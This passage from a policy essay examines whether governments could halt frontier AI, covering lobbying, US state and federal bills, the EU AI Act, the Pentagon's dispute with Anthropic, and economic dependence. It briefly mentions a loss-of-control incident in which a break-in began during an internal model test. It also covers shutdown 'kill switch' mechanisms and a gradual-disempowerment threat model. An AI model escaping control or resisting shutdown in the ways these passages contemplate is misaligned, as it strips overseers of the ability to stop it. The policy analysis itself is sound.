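| US-China "joint guardrails" | None | Announced by Trump, no details |
| Paris Call | None | Signed without the United States or China |
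| UN global framework | November 2027 | Requested by the Secretary-General |
| G20 pact | November 2027 | No public text |

The US and Chinese governments have not tried to negotiate a joint halt, so this record does not show that one is out of reach. In the 1946 talks on atomic weapons, the United States and the Soviet Union each put forward a detailed plan and explained why it could not accept the other's. In 2026 Trump refused to slow down while America was ahead, and Beijing refused a slowdown designed in America and paired with chip controls. Neither has had to respond to an offer in which both countries would stop on the same terms and let each other verify it.

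This untried opportunity may not be a good one. The two governments may have avoided the subject because each expects the other to refuse, and China would probably resist inspections of its data centers if asked. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, thinks both want to avoid a catastrophe but won't take aggressive action together because they value AI too much as a means of competition. Her prediction is sound for the next summit but less reliable over several years, given how much Trump's language changed in eight weeks.

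In Miami, the presidents could define an AI incident in writing, name the officials who will answer the line, and say what at least one of the joint guardrails would forbid. These are fairly modest steps, and if the presidents can't manage them, a treaty with inspectors is a long way off. The Chinese diplomat Qiu Wenxing wants 2027 to be a "year of implementation" for relations between the two countries, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao.

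Even if the UN and G20 efforts succeed on schedule, the delay will make monitoring harder. By November 2027, governments would have to find and monitor clusters about a third of today's size, in a world with many more chips, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites.

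## Lobbying over AI law in the United States and the European Union

An American president who agreed with China to halt AI would still have to impose the halt on American companies, and Congress has not passed a law written for that purpose. The European Union has such a law, but it covers only models on the European market. AI companies and their investors have lobbied against such laws in both places, and a few have lobbied for them. If the industry controlled the lawmakers, no government could halt AI, even if a rival country were willing to halt too and there were a complete register of chips.

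### Capture, lobbying and blocked bills

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He expected every industry with enough political power to try to keep out new competitors, who would otherwise share any favours it won. When he wrote, American regulators had not allowed a new trunk airline since 1938. In the 1930s, Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds of cargo if they competed with the railways and 14,000 if they did not. Stigler thought voters would reject many such rules in an informed referendum, but they cannot vote on every issue and have to leave most to representatives.

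The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and David Moss of Harvard Business School define regulatory capture more strictly. Under their definition, quoted in New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, regulation is captured when it consistently or repeatedly serves the industry instead of the public "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges capture must therefore show that a policy harms the public and that the industry brought it about. Carpenter and Moss also treat capture as a matter of degree.

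Lobbying alone does not meet this definition. Companies know things about their products that legislators need to know, and a firm that persuades officials to pass a good law has not captured them. Blocking a law is harder to classify. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket, an online economics publication, that the statutes Congress has passed can stand in for the public interest. Outsiders can then judge an agency against those statutes, but they have no such standard when lobbyists prevent a statute from passing. A captured agency is probably a bigger obstacle to halting AI than a blocked bill, because legislators can reintroduce the bill after the next election.

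### What experts on AI policy have seen

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, held in January and February 2024, about which channels of industry influence mattered most. Most of the experts were American, and they included congressional staff, academics and think tank researchers. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose models.

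| Channel | What companies do | Interviews naming it (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Meet officials privately, host dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund researchers and supply their computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefit from officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
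| Media capture | Influence news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Give money, or favours such as speaking invitations | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Send officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

A common form of agenda-setting is to tell legislators that regulation would mean losing the race with China. Another is to publish a voluntary policy, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which legislators may use as a template. A former congressional staffer said large companies may want the law to require what they already do, so that they avoid new costs while their competitors have to catch up.

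Wei and colleagues cite a count in which the number of lobbyists working on AI in Washington rose by 120% in 2023, and industry had hired 85% of them. Most of the experts worried that regulatory capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's main concern. Most of the experts did not think American AI policy was captured yet.

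These are opinions from early 2024, before the industry began spending heavily on elections. Experts described donations as important in only four interviews, though another expert expected them to become so.

Few studies have measured any of these channels. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Business comments cited less evidence than other comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and law. If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical material, their comments should have contained more of it than other people's. Tran and colleagues conclude that companies probably do not capture agencies through comments alone. This is mildly reassuring, but the experts worried about private meetings,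 which leave no public file to analyse, and hardly at all about comments.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) take a much darker view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, they found retaliation against whistleblowers and lawmakers, large political donations, and officials who owned shares in companies they regulated. These findings are good evidence that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but we have to follow particular bills to see how often they succeed.

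### How state laws lost the power to stop a model

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million to train to have a safety plan before training and to be able to shut the model down completely. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Anthropic obtained amendments and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, arguing that it covered only the largest models and could give the public a false sense of security.

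A year later Newsom signed another of Wiener's bills, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing whistleblowers, but it omits SB 1047's requirement that they be able to shut a model down. Newsom's objection to SB 1047's compute threshold can't explain the omission, because SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The objection did have some merit, since better training methods keep making smaller runs more dangerous.

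Something similar happened in New York. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to changes that removed this ban and brought the bill closer to California's law.

The industry failed to prevent regulation in two of the most important states, but neither law lets officials stop a model. We cannot tell how much of this the lobbyists achieved, because both governors also had their own reasons for not wanting to drive away a growing industry. The pattern fits the fear of Wei's interviewees that regulation would require little more than the companies already do.

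### Washington's attempts to override the states

Large technology companies have increasingly asked Congress for a national standard that would override, or "preempt", state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. This vote is hard to reconcile with a Senate captured by the industry, but many senators were defending states' rights or laws that protect children, so the vote is weak evidence of how they would treat a halt to AI.

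A second attempt in Congress also failed, and on 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the order directed federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. Florida's Republican governor and California's Democratic governor objected.

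The order did not cancel any state law. Farmer (2026), in *Executive Order On AI Policy Sets Up Likely Litigations*, explains that states can keep enforcing a law until a court blocks it. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list the onerous laws, but its review had stalled as of May 2026, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*.

The pressure may nevertheless have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before any court had ruled. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, says the new law lacks many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's law dealt mainly with discrimination,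 not catastrophes, but the case suggests that a lawsuit can lead a state to weaken its law even if the plaintiffs don't win in court.

### Bills that would let Washington stop a model

Two bipartisan bills reached the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. Both would give the federal government the power to stop a dangerous model.

| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
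|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| What the order can stop | Development, release or internal use | Operation of systems offered to outside users |
| Trigger | Imminent risk of an incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Loss of control, or unintended conduct that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
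| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ FLOP | More than $100 million of computing and at least $500 million in annual revenue |
| Maximum fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act is more useful for a halt because it covers development. According to Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order and a 90-day final order, and could renew the final order only after finding again that the risk was imminent. The company could demand a hearing, where the government would have to justify the order.

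These safeguards make sense for an emergency, but they would make a long halt almost impossible under this law. Stopping one developer for five years would take 21 consecutive final orders. Each would require evidence that the developer's model posed an imminent danger, although the usual case for a halt is that nobody knows how to make the next generation of models safe. The bill would also make such orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This might prevent a president from using older emergency powers to go further.

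The threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is another weakness. Officials could raise it by regulation, but Trahan's summary mentions no power to lower it as training becomes more efficient.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas covered by SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Representative Jay Obernolte promises "a uniform national standard" in place of a patchwork of state rules. The bill thus offers companies the single standard they have long wanted in return for a power they may dislike. In November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand, which may reduce industry support for the bill.

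Under the AI Kill Switch Act, companies rather than the government would control the shutdown mechanism. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that companies would have to keep the technical means to slow or shut down their systems and use them when ordered. Officials could first ask for a smaller step, such as disabling one capability. The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and excludes structured testing, whereas the break-in began during an internal test of an unreleased model.

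Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough. He also warns in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) that companies would do the minimum the law required and stop competing on safety. The objection about speed is fair for a cyberattack that lasts minutes, but it is weaker against a requirement to have a working off switch, which a company can build and test long before anyone needs it.

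Only one prominent bill seeks a halt. In September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes a summary that defines superintelligence as systems able to "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". This definition covers much more than AI far beyond human ability, and Reason complained in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A broad definition makes it harder for companies to break the ban unnoticed, but gives them more reason to fight the bill. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

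None of the three bills has become law. The House Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Ted Lieu, the Democrat who sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act, wants it passed before this Congress ends in January, when he joins the leadership of the new Democratic majority in the House.

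### What the election money bought

Super PACs are American political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that one of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and copied the methods of a cryptocurrency group that punished hostile candidates and supported friendly ones in both parties. Leading the Future wants one national framework for AI with light rules. *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Scripps News, 2026) puts its funds at $125 million and lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz among its donors.

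Leading the Future's main opponent, Public First, supports stricter regulation. Public First Action, part of the same network as Public First, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* compares the two sides' results, although two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
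|---|---|---|
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates who won | 41 | 10 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future won 85% of its races and Public First 59%, but this does not show that Leading the Future had more influence, because it supported many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. Most of its riskier candidates lost, including Republicans in Montana and North Carolina and Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, a state Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Committees linked to the network spent more than $4 million on Graham.

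Leading the Future's greatest success was in June, when Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary in Manhattan. Such campaigns are partly meant to frighten other lawmakers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the group wanted lawmakers to avoid AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. If intimidation worked, election results would not show it, because the effect would be that lawmakers were afraid to write bills. However, legislators from both parties introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act about a month after Bores lost. In November, voters elected Wiener to Congress, as well as Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's original AI law.

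The industry's political spending also became a liability. HR NEWS reports that, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal records, the two networks put $50.7 million into the primaries, but by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In September Brockman cancelled a planned further donation of $25 million. Two months later he and Altman proposed limits on superintelligence, while the group he had helped to fund was still campaigning for light regulation. Wei and colleagues had already noted that many companies support regulation much more in public than in private.

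Neither network has given up. Leading the Future plans to keep spending in the 2028 campaign, according to the UA.News article *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

### Europe's power to withdraw a model

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that disobey up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The Commission can change this figure as training becomes more efficient, so the law could still cover powerful models that take less computation to train.

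The EU's AI Act mostly does not regulate research and development until a model goes on the market, so a Californian company could withdraw a model from Europe and keep training its successor. The EU therefore cannot halt AI on its own, though losing European customers would hurt a company, and the threat might make it more careful.

Companies tried hard to weaken the EU AI Act. One of Wei's interviewees said that 77% of the meetings on AI that senior Commission officials registered in 2023 were with industry. Other interviewees described attempts to widen the exemption for open-source models and to raise the compute threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. Cédric O, a former French minister, co-founded the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted the company from the requirements. The final Act still regulates general-purpose models.

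The industry had more success after the Act passed. In July 2025 more than 40 European business leaders, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in applying it. The Commission publicly refused, but in November it proposed a package, the digital omnibus, that would postpone the rules on high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The package would also postpone rules for AI in products such as medical devices until August 2028.

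Lobbying by European and American companies may have contributed to the proposed delay, but the French and German governments also wanted one, and the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. A regulator with no sympathy for the industry might have postponed the rules too. The proposal left the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models unchanged, so the lobbying did not remove Europe's power to withdraw a frontier model.

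### The charge that safety rules are the real capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said hurt start-ups. His accusation resembles Stigler's theory, in which established firms welcome rules that newcomers cannot afford to follow.

Amodei replied that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers and that SB 53, which the company supported, spared smaller developers. SB 53's main requirements apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The FRONTIER Act's heavier duties similarly begin at $1 billion of AI spending over three years. One expert who spoke to Wei and colleagues said the worry about barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars, because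 the price already keeps newcomers out.

Trump made a different objection when Amodei and other AI leaders called for a slowdown in September. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Stigler would have answered that they ask for regulation when they expect to gain from it. But Trump and Sacks cannot both be right, because the same rules could not both bankrupt Anthropic and enrich it.

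I think the charge is stronger against a halt than against the laws Anthropic has supported so far, because a halt would protect today's leading developers from newcomers, as Eichengreen and his co-authors warned. But those developers would also lose the growth their investors are paying for, so they might not benefit overall.

A company's motives do not determine whether a rule is good. By Carpenter and Moss's definition, a rule that benefits Anthropic is capture only if it also harms the public. Whether it does depends on how dangerous AI is. The same test applies to the rules Andreessen wants. Wei and colleagues are suspicious of companies that accuse others of capture when doing so serves their own interests.

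### What voters want

By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, according to an NBC exit poll reported by NDTV Profit. In another exit poll, 56% said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote. In 2023, the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of American voters wanted slower AI development and 8% wanted it faster. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute found that 64% of adults thought superhuman AI should never be built, or not until it was proven safe. Both organisations campaign for stricter rules, and people can answer such questions without weighing the drawbacks, but the margins are too large for wording alone to explain.

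Opposition to data centers has had more effect on elections. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) credits it with helping Democrats defeat Republican incumbents in Texas and Ohio, where many data centers are being built. Musk alone spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas.

These results show that politicians can oppose the industry and win, which weakens the main threat that groups such as Leading the Future can make, but they should not be read as votes for a halt. HR NEWS attributes the backlash more to electricity bills than to abstract fears about AI, and says that before the election voters did not rank AI high among the issues that decided their votes. Someone who opposes a data center nearby may be content to see it built in another state. Local bans also restrict only American computing power, so they amount to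 a small unilateral slowdown.

### Lost power or lost time

On this evidence, the industry has not captured American AI policy in Carpenter and Moss's sense. Companies lost the 99–1 vote, failed to stop laws in California and New York, and spent millions on losing candidates. In September, the heads of several leading labs asked for a slower pace and President Trump refused, which would be unlikely if the industry controlled the government. His refusal is better evidence of his own wish to win the race, though that wish is partly due to the influence of the investors and executives around him.

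Lobbying has probably had more effect on what the laws contain. California dropped the requirement to be able to shut a model down, and New York dropped the ban on dangerous releases. Congress has never put a power to halt AI into a working law, so nobody has had to persuade a legislature to give it up. Congress can still create that power whenever it has the votes, so lobbying has delayed it but not removed it.

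Delay can make a compute threshold outdated, however. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 about 26 months ago. If training efficiency has tripled every year since, a developer now needs only about 10²⁵ FLOP to match a model that needed 10²⁶ at the time of the veto. The FRONTIER Act, written almost two years after the veto, still uses 10²⁶.

The next Congress could correct this, but Trump can veto its bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. By then, training the same model would take slightly less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

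## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and government dependence on AI

A government with the legal power to halt AI might still not dare to use that power if its armed forces, its budget and its voters' savings all relied on AI. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to stop using the models of one company, Anthropic, in the middle of a war. It needed more than seven months, and the resulting lawsuits made many of its internal records public.

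### Two limits the Pentagon would not accept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. The company's terms let them use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means to block forbidden uses. Both restrictions were in force when the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

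That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. The Pentagon replied that no vendor should "insert itself into the chain of command", as Fortune (2026) reported. Amodei answered that the limits covered broad areas of use, not decisions in the field.

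The best evidence for the Pentagon's fear comes from Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. He testified that Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception. A military has good reason to refuse such an arrangement. The Pentagon could also have changed suppliers, and Amodei offered more than once to help it do so.

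On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's leaders that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and gave them three days to accept his terms. If they refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or force it to provide Claude without limits under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they imply that Anthropic is both a danger to the military and essential to it.

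Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies from hostile countries.

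### Seven months to remove one model

The government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it within a week. Removing it was harder for the Pentagon because its contractors had built Claude into other systems. The most important was Maven, which the software company Palantir runs and the Pentagon uses to organise intelligence.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's order. Maven, which reportedly ran Claude at the time, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, Newsweek reported in November. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in the town of Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Amodei said in June that he did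 not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the school strike, which fits the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model.

During the war the deadline for removing Claude kept moving.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Hegseth announces a six-month phase-out | 27 August |
| 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gives units 180 days | 2 September |
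| 2 April | Davies issues a new order with another 180 days | 29 September |
| 5 October | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products | |

Davies's March order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News. Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that only she could grant exceptions, and only for critical missions "where no viable alternative exists". Officials evidently thought some missions might have no substitute for Claude, though the provision for exceptions does not show that any did.

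Some of the delay probably had legal causes. A judge suspended the designation a week before Davies's second order. Breaking Defense (2026) found that the new order was almost identical to the old one but no longer called Anthropic "an unacceptable supply chain risk". Davies may have reset the deadline mainly to give the removal a legal basis that the judge had not blocked.

Accounts of the last months contradict each other. On 10 September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and that all the Maven work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Several people familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude in late September, including in operations against Iran, and multiple sources described it as embedded in Maven. Many of these sources were anonymous,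 and Michael had an interest in making the change look easy. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, thought the time the change took showed that such models "are not just plug and play".

Nobody has published a measurement of what the military lost by switching. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems, but attributed the difference to the government's approved tools, which do not let staff build AI agents.

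Michael also said it was a mistake to rely on a single model, whichever company made it. The Pentagon now uses several, so it depends less on any one company but just as much on the industry. Its experience with Claude shows how long it takes to replace one frontier model with another. Doing without frontier models altogether would be much harder, and the Pentagon has not tried it.

### Two courts and two laws

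Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had used two different laws against it.

| | Federal district court, California | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 military procurement law | A 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, 2–1 |
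| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's public statements? | Yes | No |
| Other orders | Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on contractors also unlawful | Not at issue |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. Her evidence included an email that Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation, saying that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April the government also began discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model against cyber threats. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, reportedly started to deploy it. It is hard to see why officials would do this with a company they thought was a saboteur.

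The government also changed its argument. In mid-March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, alter or disable a model once the military has installed it, the government relied instead on the risk that the company might secretly tamper with a later version.

The appeals court in Washington found this sufficient, with Judge Gregory Katsas writing that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" such tampering (Associated Press, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation, saying that judges should not manage how the military obtains AI during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in September, had called the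 Pentagon's conduct "spectacular overreach" at a hearing in May (Whitford, 2026).

The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but the California ruling still protects Anthropic's other business, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* explains. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the judges had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, and the court does not appear to have decided yet.

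### A strong state that wanted more AI

This dispute supports doubts that governments would ever halt AI. The Pentagon wanted more AI with fewer conditions, and in January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. He was prepared to compel a company to supply its model for uses the company considered unsafe. A developer that stopped improving its models for safety reasons might face similar pressure if the military wanted the next version. However, Hegseth threatened only to take an existing model, and a court might not let him order a company to train a new one.

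The rivalry that keeps one company from slowing down alone also weakens any conditions it sets alone, and it made Anthropic's limits easy to override. Hegseth told the company that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. Yet OpenAI, which first accepted the Pentagon's terms, added limits on surveillance after protests from the public and its own staff, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. If all the leading developers had insisted on the same two limits from the start, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, use weaker models or try to force the companies to drop them.

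The same events show how much power the state has over a leading developer. Agencies cut Anthropic off within hours of a social media post. More than 100 business customers contacted the company in alarm, and Anthropic told the court that the penalties together could cost it several billion dollars in 2026.

The government's decision to remove Claude is some evidence against Alfour's fear that governments can no longer act against the industry's wishes. Four technology trade associations filed a brief on Anthropic's side, and the military gave up a tool it was using in a war. But the government had substitutes, and Anthropic's competitors gained the business, so the decision did not set the government against the whole industry in the way a halt would.

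The penalties also did nothing to slow Anthropic's research. They targeted its customers, and no order restricted what it could train. The company's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It might have earned less if Judge Lin had not suspended the penalties in March, but a company with so much private business can survive losing the government as a customer.

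The rulings are mildly encouraging for a future halt. Judges who defer to the Pentagon on a supplier during a war might also defer to a president who called the next generation of models a threat to national security. Lin's ruling would restrain a government that singled out a critic or gave a company no chance to respond, but a halt that applied equally to every developer could avoid both problems. However, both cases concern what the government and its contractors may buy, so neither gives the government power over training that a company does for itself.

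### A request to stop one kind of research

According to The New York Times, the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026 to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The two companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found in existing systems. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public.

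The companies replied on 5 December with a joint statement that did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. That may satisfy the NSA, whose main worry is presumably that the findings will leak. But the two companies had spent the autumn calling for a slower pace, and they did not publicly agree to stop even one line of research when the government reportedly asked.

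The NSA asked companies to stop and does not seem to have tried to compel them, so the episode shows only whether they were willing. The agency also did not want the research to end, since the small team would have carried on. As in the dispute over Claude, officials wanted to control a capability and keep it for the state. This is a recognisable motive for restricting AI, but it would be more likely to lead to secret government programmes than to a halt that rivals could inspect.

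The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing the research, arguing that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs. This familiar objection to a unilateral halt is probably stronger for cryptography than for frontier models, because a mathematical attack can fit into a short paper, while training a frontier model still requires a very large data center.

### What the economy has staked on AI

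For most governments, the economy is a bigger source of dependence than the army. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who advised President Obama, calculated that computing equipment and software made up about 4% of American output in the first half of 2025 but accounted for 92% of its growth. A halt would not remove all of that growth. Furman thought that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and cheaper electricity would have helped other industries make up perhaps about half of the loss. Much of the equipment is also imported, so factories in Asia would lose some of the spending.

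The companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing on 2 November that it had committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the rate of its latest quarter, and it excludes employee pay. Investors accept this because they expect revenue to keep growing quickly. If a halt froze Anthropic's models at their present quality, the company would have to find many more uses for them to meet these commitments, while competing for customers with free models only a few months behind.

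The suppliers and lenders on the other side of such contracts would share the loss, as would savers, many of whom own shares in AI companies through pension and index funds without having chosen to. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what a halt would cost them. The nearest substitute is an estimate for a stock market crash. Gita Gopinath, formerly the second-ranking official at the International Monetary Fund, wrote in The Economist in October 2025 that a fall in share prices on the scale of the dot-com crash would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors more than $15 trillion. She expected it to cut American growth by about two percentage points.

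A halt could be milder than this, because developers would still earn money from existing models, or worse, if it surprised companies with large debts. It would probably also cut tax revenue from capital gains, which fell by about 60% in the United States between 2000 and 2002, after the dot-com crash. At the same time, governments would have to pay for inspectors and perhaps for rescuing lenders.

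On 5 November 2026, two days after the midterm elections, the Nasdaq index fell 5.5% and stood about 12% below its October record. Chip shares lost a quarter of their value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the Democrats' victory would slow data center construction. The prospect of fairly modest restrictions thus contributed to a fall in share prices, and any politician considering a halt will have noticed. But the fall also reduced the wealth that a later halt could destroy, and neither government nor industry treated it as an emergency.

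Costs on this scale do not make a halt impossible. In 2020 governments closed large parts of their economies within weeks to slow the spread of COVID-19, and world output fell by about 3% that year. They acted because people were already dying in large numbers. A halt to AI would require a comparable sacrifice to prevent a disaster that had not yet happened, and the economic cost of halting rises with every data center that companies build on credit.

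### When a state needs its citizens less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes a deeper kind of dependence. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them to pay taxes, staff government offices and fight in the army. A government that loses its citizens' cooperation soon loses its revenue and power. Elections and rights rest partly on the state's need for its citizens. If AI does most of the work and AI companies pay most of the taxes, a state can ignore its citizens with much less risk to its revenue and power.

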